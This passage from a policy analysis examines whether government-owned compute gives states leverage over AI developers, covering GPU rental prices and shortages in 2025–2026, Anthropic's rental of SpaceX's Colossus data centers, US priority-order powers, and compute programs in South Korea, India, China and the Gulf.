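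Small developers may also release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't take such a model back, so any safety check has to come before release. BigScience, a large international research project, has already used Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, to train an open model called BLOOM, which was about as large as GPT-3. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open language models, has since obtained over 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines.

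If those chips were all H100s running at top speed, 10 million GPU-hours would allow about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is over a hundred times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, but only a fourteenth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The real figure would be several times lower, since some of the chips are older and none runs at full speed all the time. A testing condition on such a grant would therefore apply to capable models, though probably not to the most dangerous ones of their time. The condition would also change the project's behavior, because the project could not easily find as much compute elsewhere.

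Users of public compute could also develop tests that frontier developers adopt, as academics have already done with tests of ability. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, and within about a year OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to advertise their models. A good test of dangerous behavior might spread in the same way, especially if regulators or customers began to ask for the results. But companies adopted SWE-bench because high scores help them sell their products, and they have less reason to volunteer for a test that could delay a release. SWE-bench also spread without the help of any condition on compute, so its success supports funding research on safety tests more than it supports requiring every recipient to run them.

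### The 2023 proposals

Some researchers wanted Britain to build conditions into AIRR from the start. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, published in 2023 by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, criticized a government-commissioned review for recommending a large investment in compute while hardly discussing how to govern its use. The authors included researchers from GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and one from OpenAI. They proposed tiered access, in which users who wanted larger amounts of compute would have to show they would use it responsibly or submit their systems to outside review.

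Whittlestone and colleagues did not expect tiered access alone to deal with frontier developers. They also suggested that companies report very large training runs to the government, and perhaps eventually be required to get a license for them. Cloud providers would have to check the identity and purposes of their largest customers. These measures would apply to a developer whether or not it used public compute. Whittlestone and colleagues also recommended that AIRR give academics access to existing frontier models, since studying those models might do more to hold companies to account than training new ones. NAIRR provides some of this access through credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that depends on the companies' willingness to donate them.

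### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, thinks public compute may strengthen the companies it is supposed to counterbalance. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Vipra and Myers West argued that compute was so scarce that NAIRR would probably have to contract with one of the large cloud providers. The task force that designed NAIRR had called for at least 18 providers so that none would dominate it. But a bill then before Congress did not require the program to work across different clouds, so its users could have become dependent on one. Vipra and Myers West made a similar point about the CHIPS Act, saying that a few dominant manufacturers were well placed to collect its subsidies.

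NAIRR has turned out to be less dependent on any single cloud than some feared, but Nvidia and Microsoft are among its largest donors. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips too. The money involved is trivial to Nvidia, so the greater effect is probably on its future customers. Much AI software relies on CUDA, a set of programming tools that works only with Nvidia's chips, so students who learn on Nvidia hardware will find it easier to keep using it. Governments can reduce this effect by buying from other suppliers. Britain's Dawn uses Intel chips, and some EuroHPC machines use AMD's.

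This objection also applies to safety conditions. If a program's main suppliers are frontier developers or invest in them, they may resist terms that could later become a model for regulation. They can do so quietly by offering less when their pledges come up for renewal.

### The burden on small developers

Many safety measures cost about the same however large the developer is. Suppose an outside test costs $500,000. That would equal a sixth of the value of the Sovereign AI fund's largest allocation and exceed the value of AIRR's largest ordinary allocation. If only recipients of public compute had to pay for the test, the developers with the least money would bear a cost that their largest competitors avoided.

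Startups can also get compute from cloud companies, which give out credits to win long-term customers. Vipra and Myers West report that Oracle was offering AI startups credits worth several hundred thousand dollars, close to the value of a large AIRR grant. A public program with strict conditions could therefore send startups to the companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce.

Because acceptance is voluntary, a condition can't leave a recipient much worse off than having no program would. The harm is that small developers get less help catching up than a more generous program would have given them. Slow approval can do as much damage as the condition. EuroHPC's largest scientific grants require a six-month peer review, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). To attract startups, the AI Factories promise decisions on smaller requests within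 two to four working days, which leaves little time for a serious safety review.

Tiered access would avoid most of this burden. A startup could get 5,000 GPU-hours after a simple identity check, while a project that wanted 10 million would have to accept outside testing before releasing a model. The program could also pay for the tests. On a 10-million-hour grant worth about $30 million, a $500,000 test would add less than 2 percent to the cost.

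## Would a shortage of chips or a change in rental prices give state compute more weight?

Frontier developers can ignore public compute as long as they can rent what they need commercially. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could not rent enough. Cloud companies had run out of spare chips, rents on new contracts had risen almost 40 percent in five months, and Anthropic was rationing its customers' use of its models. It solved the problem by renting a data center from a competitor. No government is known to have had a computer of similar size available. In the next shortage, a government will be able to help only if it already has chips or has the legal power to get them ahead of other customers.

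### Rental prices since 2023

The table shows hourly rental prices for one H100, from *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. The ranges leave out the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the market.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | – | $6.62 |
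| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

A customer with a one-year contract commits to paying for the whole year, while an on-demand customer pays a higher rate to be able to stop at any time. The composite index averages prices from many providers and gives the most weight to the hyperscalers.

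Demand for H100s surged in 2023 after ChatGPT's success. Rents then fell for more than two years as Nvidia shipped more chips. The midpoint of the range of one-year H100 rents rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, though most people in the industry had expected rents to fall further once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 percent during 2026 by May. Even so, a one-year H100 contract in April 2026 cost about a fifth less than in early 2023, when the H100 was Nvidia's best chip.

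In mid-October, EconoTimes reported that completed rentals at smaller AI clouds averaged $2.74, up 4.6 percent in 30 days. The median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53, but customers who rent many chips for a long time usually negotiate a lower rate than the advertised one.

The newest series is Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, updated in November 2026, which groups advertised prices by chip age. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the latest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. For the H100's generation it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the increase for the latest chips probably reflects changes in which chips were on the market. But if scarcity is worst for the newest chips, public machines will gain less leverage from it, because governments tend to keep a supercomputer for five years or more.

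### How a posted price can hide a shortage

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite index fell by four cents while the price of one-year contracts rose 38 percent and on-demand chips sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that cloud companies usually keep on-demand prices fixed for months. When demand rises, the number of idle chips falls first. The price may not move until none are left, and by then a customer can't rent at the posted price.

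Most rentals by value are under privately negotiated contracts. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers to estimate these prices. It also helps customers find chips, so it sees the market closely but has some stake in the market being busy. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none. Some customers were paying $14 an hour for Blackwell chips on Amazon's spot market, where Amazon rents out spare capacity that it can take back at short notice. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

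Frontier developers need far larger blocks. They typically sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts, enough to run about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They have also been renewing contracts on their older chips, which keeps those chips from returning to the market. A developer that suddenly needs 200,000 chips can't look up a price, because nobody advertises a block that large.

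### What made chips scarce

The demand came mainly from AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software and use far more compute than a chatbot answering a question. Image and video generation added to it. SemiAnalysis argues that if these tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise far before customers cut back.

Supply could not respond quickly, partly because memory chips were scarce. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were roughly four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centers as a result. The shortage also made used equipment more valuable. TrendForce, a market research firm, describes an H200 system that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 and was worth 3 million after more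 than a year of use.

An AI processor also needs stacks of very fast memory mounted beside it in a step called advanced packaging. Taiwan's TSMC does most of this packaging and makes most of the processors. Its most advanced production lines were full, and new ones take years to build. A finished chip can't be used until its data center has power, and prices for gas turbines and data-center space were also rising. Governments have some influence over power and sites, but that influence is separate from what they can do with their own chips.

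### Anthropic turns to a competitor

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute did not keep up. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reports that the company made subscribers' allowances run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when demand was highest. Such limits move some work to quieter hours, but they also give customers a reason to try OpenAI or Google.

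On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of xAI, which had merged with SpaceX in February. By June the deal also covered part of the larger Colossus 2. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, reports that Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. After the first three months, either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that SpaceX had asked for this short commitment.

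SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out Colossus 1. Its engineers had trouble connecting the site to the company's other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips, according to Bloomberg's reporting, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX was meanwhile training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to its stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic therefore found a huge block of chips partly by luck.

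The price works out to about $5.27 per GPU-hour. In March, H100s on one-year contracts rented for about $2.35, and SemiAnalysis put the newer B200 at $3.68 in April. Even if all 325,000 chips had been B200s, Anthropic was paying about $4.5 billion a year more than the market rate. Some of that premium may have paid for the 90-day exit and the convenience of a single large block, but much of it probably reflects how badly Anthropic needed the chips.

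A government with an equally large machine available could have charged the ordinary rent and asked for safety conditions instead of the premium. By the earlier worked example's arithmetic, $4.5 billion is about eight times what a one-month delay to a new model would cost Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue. The example's smaller machine, with 10,000 chips, would be worth about $460 million for a year at $5.27 per chip per hour, instead of $263 million, but that is still less than the $560 million of revenue that such a delay would cost.

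No government is known to have had the larger machine. State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which lists Nvidia clusters as of October 1, 2026, includes these:

| Cluster | Nvidia chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, SpaceX | 230,000 | Running |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 | Running |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | Running |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 | Running |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | Running |
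| MareNostrum 5, Spain | 4,480 | Running |
| Solstice, US | 100,000 | Planning |

The five public machines that were running had a total of about 50,000 chips, less than a quarter as many as Colossus 1. They were spread across five countries and fully occupied with researchers' work. The index leaves out El Capitan, which uses AMD chips, but the weapons laboratory that runs it could have spared little of the machine's time.

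The shortage did not push smaller developers toward governments either. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American startup, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute until 2029. Each monthly payment is more than four times what NSF is paying for five years of NAIRR's operations center. Google also rented capacity from SpaceX. When staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic, the company replied that its business did not substantially depend on them, partly because the shortage would make it easy to find other customers for the chips.

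Anthropic has since agreed to spend much more with SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion into 2029. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to lease chips in data centers set up for its own use, partly to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Meanwhile, short-term compute is expensive. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic took delivery of $5 billion of it in the third quarter, and that total compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. A public machine could be an attractive stopgap, but it would become less attractive once the new capacity arrived.

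### Getting chips in time

A government that starts buying chips during a shortage joins the same queue as other buyers, and its purchasing process is usually slower. A year after the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, the machine was still in planning. SpaceX, by contrast, went from 220,000 chips at Colossus 2 in June 2026 to 550,000 in late September, according to Musk.

A shortage that raises rental prices also reduces how much compute a public program can rent from private clouds. At $1.70 an hour, $10 million buys about 5.9 million GPU-hours. At $2.35, it buys 4.3 million, or 28 percent fewer. With fewer hours to give out and more requests from universities and startups, officials would find it hard to justify giving any to Anthropic.

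A government could keep chips in reserve, but leaving 100,000 H100s idle would waste about $2 billion a year at March 2026 rents. It would be cheaper to let researchers use a large machine on the condition that the government could reassign part of it in an emergency. Reassignment would interrupt the researchers' experiments, and many would object if the capacity went to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

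The government would also have to act fast. One-year rents passed $2 an hour in late January 2026, chips were almost impossible to find by March, and Anthropic had its deal in early May. A program that needed six months to review an application would have been too slow. To take part, it would have needed standard terms for large developers, including the safety conditions, in place before the shortage began.

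### Priority orders

The US government can sometimes have its orders filled before those of other customers. Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders that promote the national defense. Under the Commerce Department's rules, orders rated DX go ahead of those rated DO, and both go ahead of unrated orders. A supplier must pass the rating on when it buys parts for the order, so the priority applies down the supply chain. The rules also cover services, so officials could perhaps demand cloud time as well as chips.

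The orders must serve national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include energy, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A supercomputer for the nuclear weapons laboratories clearly qualifies, while a program that lends chips to universities would be harder to justify. The act also lets the president control how a product is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that the product is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting that market.

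The government still has to pay for chips it buys under a rated order, and a supplier can turn down a buyer that won't accept its usual terms of sale. A supplier that can't meet the delivery date has to reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage. The act doesn't bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, although Nvidia would have to put the government first when allocating the chips it received. Congress also grants these powers for limited periods, so a long-term compute program couldn't count on having them.

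Using priority orders to gain leverage over frontier developers would be legally risky. Suppose officials took delivery of chips that Amazon had ordered for Anthropic, then offered Anthropic time on them in return for safety tests. Anthropic could argue in court that the government had created the scarcity to regulate the company, which had little to do with defense. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs also relied on the Defense Production Act, but it used the Act's power to collect information from industry, which doesn't entitle the government to anyone's chips.

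### Four ways the market could change

Conditions could differ from those of early 2026. The table shows how four larger changes would likely affect rents and lists the signs that each was coming.

| Change | Effect on rents | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Supply shock in Taiwan | Sharp rise | TSMC suspends shipments; cloud companies withdraw delivery dates; used servers sell for more than new ones did |
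| Collapse in AI financing | Probably a fall, after some disruption | Bond sales fail; hyperscalers cut capex forecasts for lack of money; cloud companies miss deadlines for raising funds |
| Glut of chips | Steady fall | On-demand chips stay idle; contracts get shorter; renters sublet at a loss |
| Legal limit on private training | Unclear | A bill sets a compute threshold and exempts approved public facilities; legislators fund those facilities |

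No single sign is enough. Used H200 systems were already gaining value in 2026, for example, without any interruption in Taiwan.

#### A supply shock in Taiwan

An earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips. Chips already in data centers would keep running, so developers would at first keep their existing compute but struggle to add more. Anthropic has signed up for $125–150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, and much of it will need chips that don't exist yet.

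In a shortage, Anthropic and OpenAI would be more exposed than Google and Meta, which own large stocks of chips, because they mostly rent theirs. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs." Anthropic and OpenAI might then want time on a public machine. If Solstice were finished, its 240,000 H100-equivalents would equal a fifth of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. But if Anthropic's compute grows fourfold in 2026, as Epoch AI thinks possible, Solstice would equal only a twentieth of it by the end of the year.

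Startups whose contracts were about to expire would need public compute most, since they could not outbid the large developers. The government would also urgently need its own chips, especially in a war. It would have a much stronger legal case for priority orders than it had in 2026. Its influence over frontier developers would probably come from deciding who received the remaining new chips.

#### A collapse in AI financing

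Some of Anthropic's compute suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build capacity. As Cape Fear Advisors noted, Anthropic warns in its amended filing that if this financing becomes unavailable or more expensive, capacity it has already contracted for may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Anthropic's largest suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have all invested in it, rent it chips and buy its models, as Forlini reports, so trouble at one company could spread to the others.

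The hyperscalers have less cash to absorb a shock than they did a year ago. Fitzgerald found that the four largest companies' trailing twelve-month free cash flow fell by 59 percent between the end of June and the end of September. In the third quarter alone, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. These companies can still borrow or cut spending, but smaller clouds have fewer choices. Musk said in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue, although he rents out such data centers himself and would gain if rivals failed.

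According to the amended filing, about $214 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments of all kinds is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier securing funding or a building. Only about $4 billion of that $214 billion falls due by September 2027, so supplier failures would mostly damage Anthropic's plans for later years.

A financial collapse would leave the existing chips intact. Creditors who took over a bankrupt cloud company would want to rent out its chips, and a developer with cash could rent them cheaply. Anthropic has large cash reserves, so it would be one of the last to need help. A developer without cash would also have staff and debts to pay, so a loan or an investment would be more useful to it than GPU-hours. The government could attach conditions to that funding that covered the whole company, as it did when it rescued banks in 2008–09, but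 the conditions would probably last only until the company could raise private money again.

The best opportunity for public compute might come during a crash, when a government with money to spend could buy large, half-finished or bankrupt data centers at a discount and own them before the next shortage.

#### A glut

If supply overtook demand, every offer of public compute would lose value. This happened between early 2023 and October 2025, when the midpoint of one-year H100 rents fell from $3.05 to $1.70 an hour. The value of 10,000 chips for a year fell from $267 million to $149 million, and developers' incentive to accept conditions in return for them fell by the same proportion. In a glut, long contracts would also leave frontier developers paying for more chips than they needed.

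In a glut, universities and the poorest startups would still want free compute, and the same public budget would buy them more of it. A government could use the low prices to build up a reserve, but chips age quickly. In a later shortage, a developer might accept three-year-old chips for running models but refuse to train its next model on them. In October 2026, prices for completed H100 rentals were rising over the month, so a glut had not begun in that part of the market.

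#### A legal limit on private training

Suppose a law banned private training runs above a certain size but allowed them at approved public facilities. Every frontier developer that wanted to exceed that size would need the government's permission, however many chips it owned. The most it would give up for a place on a public machine would then be the profit it expected from the new model, which could be many billions of dollars, rather than the rent it saved.

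The facility would have to be large enough to train a frontier model. JUPITER would take about eight months to repeat Grok 4's training run at its chips' full theoretical speed, and 20 months at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed. Solstice, also at 40 percent, could do it in two months, but a model that needed five times as much compute would occupy the whole machine for ten. Five frontier developers would be competing for that time, and the scientists the government built the machine for would lose it.

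Developers would look for ways around the limit, such as training just below the threshold, improving their methods so that a permitted run achieved more, or moving to a country without such a law. The threshold would therefore need regular revision, and other countries with large data centers would have to adopt a similar law. Developers would also keep selling the models they already had.

If public machines were too small, legislators might let officials approve private data centers that met the same safety rules. The government could then decide who trained a frontier model, and on what terms, without supplying any chips.

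## Is the influence greater in countries where developers have fewer alternatives?

In South Korea and India, governments have used compute to change what AI startups build. The conditions they attached to it had the most effect on companies that could not have paid for a few hundred or a few thousand chips themselves. Naver, a large Korean company with its own data centers, left the government's program after a dispute over the rules and declined to return. The theory of outside options predicts this pattern, but none of these companies is a frontier developer. Governments in China and the Gulf deal with stronger developers, but those governments' influence is harder to trace to public compute.

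### South Korea's competition

In June 2025, South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that Korean organizations could run without depending on a foreign developer. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Fifteen groups of companies entered, and the ministry picked five. Judges would assess the teams' models about every six months, drop the weakest team and move its support to the others, until two remained.

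The ministry offered chips, training data and money to hire researchers from abroad. Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the teams led by Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research were each to receive 512 Nvidia B200 chips or 1,024 H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got no chips at first because they were leasing chips to the government for the contest. They entered anyway, so something other than the chips must have attracted them. All five teams applied for the data, which included broadcast video worth 20 billion won ($14 million), and all five gained the official title of "K-AI Company."

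In return, each team had to train its model from scratch and, according to Kan, Wang and Patel's *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (2026), release all the technical components openly. This was probably a concession for LG, since the license for its previous model, EXAONE 4.0, barred commercial use. Ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Frontier developers seldom let outsiders see such logs.

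Benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities, counted for 40 of the 100 points. The experts awarded another 35 points and a panel of users 25. Some of the benchmarks covered reliability and safety, but a team could do badly on those and still win.

| Date | Result | Chips for each supported team |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Ministry selects five teams | 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s |
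| January 2026 | NC AI finishes last; ministry disqualifies Naver Cloud | About 768 B200s |
| February 2026 | Motif Technologies joins | About 768 B200s |
| August 2026 | Motif drops out; LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advance | About 1,000 B200s |
| Early 2027 (planned) | Judges choose two finalists | 1,000 GPUs during 2027 |

On October 5, 2026, the ministry still expected to choose the finalists in the final round by the end of the year, but six days later *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reported that it would choose them in February.

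#### Naver and Motif

Naver scored well enough to pass the first round, but the ministry disqualified it for using image and audio components from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, without retraining them from scratch. Naver replied that it had its own components and could swap them in at any time. Kan and colleagues point out that the ministry settled the exact rule only after the teams had submitted their models.

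The ministry then invited eliminated teams and other companies to compete for a vacant place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, another large Korean technology company, all declined. People in the industry told The Financial News that a new attempt would tie up staff and that the remaining teams had a long head start (*Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round*, 2026). One added that small companies might still apply because they rarely get to use such chips. Two groups applied, led by the startups Motif and Trillion Labs (Asia Business Daily, *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*).

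Naver also had other government work. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, lists it as one of three cloud companies that house the 13,000 chips the government bought in 2025. In September 2026, a group led by Naver won a contract to build a cybersecurity model, with up to 256 B200 chips for ten months, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The ministry could exclude Naver from the contest, but it still needed the company for other projects.

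Motif, which had fewer than 30 employees and had raised $17 million, had far more to lose. Renting 768 B200 chips for six months at the April 2026 price of $3.68 an hour each would have cost it about $12 million. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that Motif's model, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China. But Motif came last with both the experts and the users, and the ministry dropped it.

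Kan and colleagues call this result baffling. The users knew which company had made each model, and the experts' criteria included "ecosystem impact", which favors large companies. Kan and colleagues think Motif may now have to leave Korea to find money and chips. If it does, the government will lose its influence over the startup by carrying out its threat. This problem is inherent in a contest that must eliminate someone every six months, because a team may lose its chips even if it has met every condition.

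#### A larger project

By October 2026, the ministry had decided that the contest was too small to produce a frontier model. Ahn (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, said 1,000 chips per team would not be enough and that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic. He hopes instead for a model that comes close to the best Chinese open models.

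Under the plan described in Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, the government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Companies would have to match the total with private money. Even then, the combined $7 billion would be only about a seventh of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026. But the government would receive shares, which could give it a say in the whole company long after the chips were obsolete.

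The largest Korean companies may need the state's chips even less by then. Kan and colleagues report plans for 5 GW of data center capacity at SK Group, the parent of SK Telecom, and 1 GW at Naver by 2029. The 768 chips that Motif used need less than 0.002 GW. Much of the new capacity will probably go to OpenAI or Anthropic, but its Korean owners could keep some for their own models.

### India's chosen developers

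India's government also selects model developers, but it supports them by paying private cloud companies for the use of their chips. These companies had committed more than 34,000 chips by May 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, puts the total at over 38,000 by August 2026 and the subsidized price at about ₹65 (75 cents) an hour. The government pays the entire compute bill for developers of foundation models and 40 percent for other users, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

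The money is therefore much more concentrated than in the American and British programs. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (2026) cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to October 2026. Foundation-model developers received 83 percent of the ₹12.75 billion in compute subsidies, while researchers and students received less than 1 percent.

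The best-known recipient is Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru. The government chose it from 67 applicants and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, which would be worth about ₹2.5 billion ($29 million) at ₹140 an hour, the lowest price suppliers bid for an H100. Sarvam's main earlier funding round raised $41 million.

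These figures are hard to reconcile with official totals. In July 2026, a minister told parliament that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That is about half of Sarvam's announced allocation, so the count may leave out the foundation-model developers, or Sarvam may have received fewer chips than the government promised.

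#### What Sarvam gave in return

The government wanted a model that an Indian company had trained from scratch, and Sarvam complied. As late as May 2025, it released a model adapted from one of Mistral's, but it has since trained its own models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam might eventually have done this anyway, but without the subsidy it would have had to spend most of its previous funding round on the compute. Other developers have produced models under the program, most recently Chariot-1, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

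Sarvam also promised to release the models under open-source licenses, Elets eGov reports. This was a smaller concession because the company had already released some earlier models openly.

The government will also get shares in Sarvam in return for the subsidized compute. The Free Press Journal reports that the government expected to hold 1–2 percent when investors valued the company at about $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15–30 million, close to the value of the chips. The public would share in any profits, but such a small stake would give officials little control unless it came with special rights.

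#### The dispute over Chinese models

In November 2026, critics asked whether Sarvam, which had received state support to develop Indian models, should have built a new service that lets customers run open models from several developers, including Chinese ones. The government denied that Sarvam had misused its support, and Sarvam said the service ran on chips bought with private money, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The conditions covered the models that Sarvam trained with public compute, so the company was free to do other work on its own chips.

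Sarvam also needs the government less than it did in 2025. Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) reports that the company raised $346 million in 2026, about twelve times the estimated value of its chip allocation. If officials offered another 4,096 chips on stricter terms, Sarvam would have enough money to refuse. The first allocation may have helped Sarvam raise these funds, because a company with a working model can attract investors more easily.

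India's developers lack money more than they lack chips. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard there was not enough demand within India for the program's chips. The government was therefore likely to encourage the suppliers to rent them to customers anywhere in the world at commercial prices. For the next 10,000 chips, the government planned to buy five years of use in advance and allocate the time to applicants. This would give the suppliers a reliable customer, but any developer with enough money could still rent chips without accepting the government's conditions.

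### China's other powers

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are much closer to the frontier than any in India or South Korea, and they have had trouble getting the best chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Davies and Vipra found that the controls hurt smaller companies most, because large ones could stockpile chips in advance.

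City governments offer startups the compute vouchers described earlier. Cities and provinces also run data centers, and the government supports exchanges that help companies obtain scarce equipment. To qualify, a company usually has to be in a particular city or province. This may influence where a startup opens its office, but the conditions Davies and Vipra list for using public compute don't include testing models or delaying releases.

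In China, the stricter rules come from the regulator. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register those services. These rules apply whether or not a company accepts compute vouchers, so complying with them doesn't show that public compute has any influence.

China's government has used both regulation and funding to try to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator was not offering them compute in return. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centers with any state funding would have to use only Chinese chips. Companies could avoid the funding rule by using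 private money, but they could not safely ignore the regulator's order.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that official pressure has limits when the alternative doesn't work well. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

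One Chinese subsidy does resemble the offers in the earlier bargaining examples. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. These chips needed 30–50 percent more power than Nvidia's for the same work, and technology companies had complained about the cost. The provinces thought it worth paying to offset part of the cost of using Chinese chips, even for companies with few alternatives and a powerful regulator.

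Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which the export controls long allowed. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in any data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that if Moonshot lost this access completely, the time between its major releases could double to a year or more.

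The rule should make China's own data centers more valuable to its developers and could give the Chinese government more influence over those developers. It is too early to know whether officials will ask for anything in return. But China cannot make up the whole loss, because its chipmakers still lag behind Nvidia. The US government now has some of the bargaining power because it can attach conditions to the licenses.

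### The Gulf: enough compute to matter

Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, is the only project discussed in this section large enough to matter to a frontier developer. With as much computing capacity per watt as OpenAI had in late 2025, it would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what the company had at the time. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain has announced a 500-megawatt data center for xAI.

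Gulf governments also supply capital. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, is a founding investor in OpenAI's Stargate project and has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in xAI and Anthropic.

The terms that governments and companies have published mostly concern trade and security. In a May 2025 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised to finance American data centers at least as large as those it builds at home. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. No published term requires OpenAI to test a model, delay a release or give Emirati officials access to its models, though private contracts may contain further terms.

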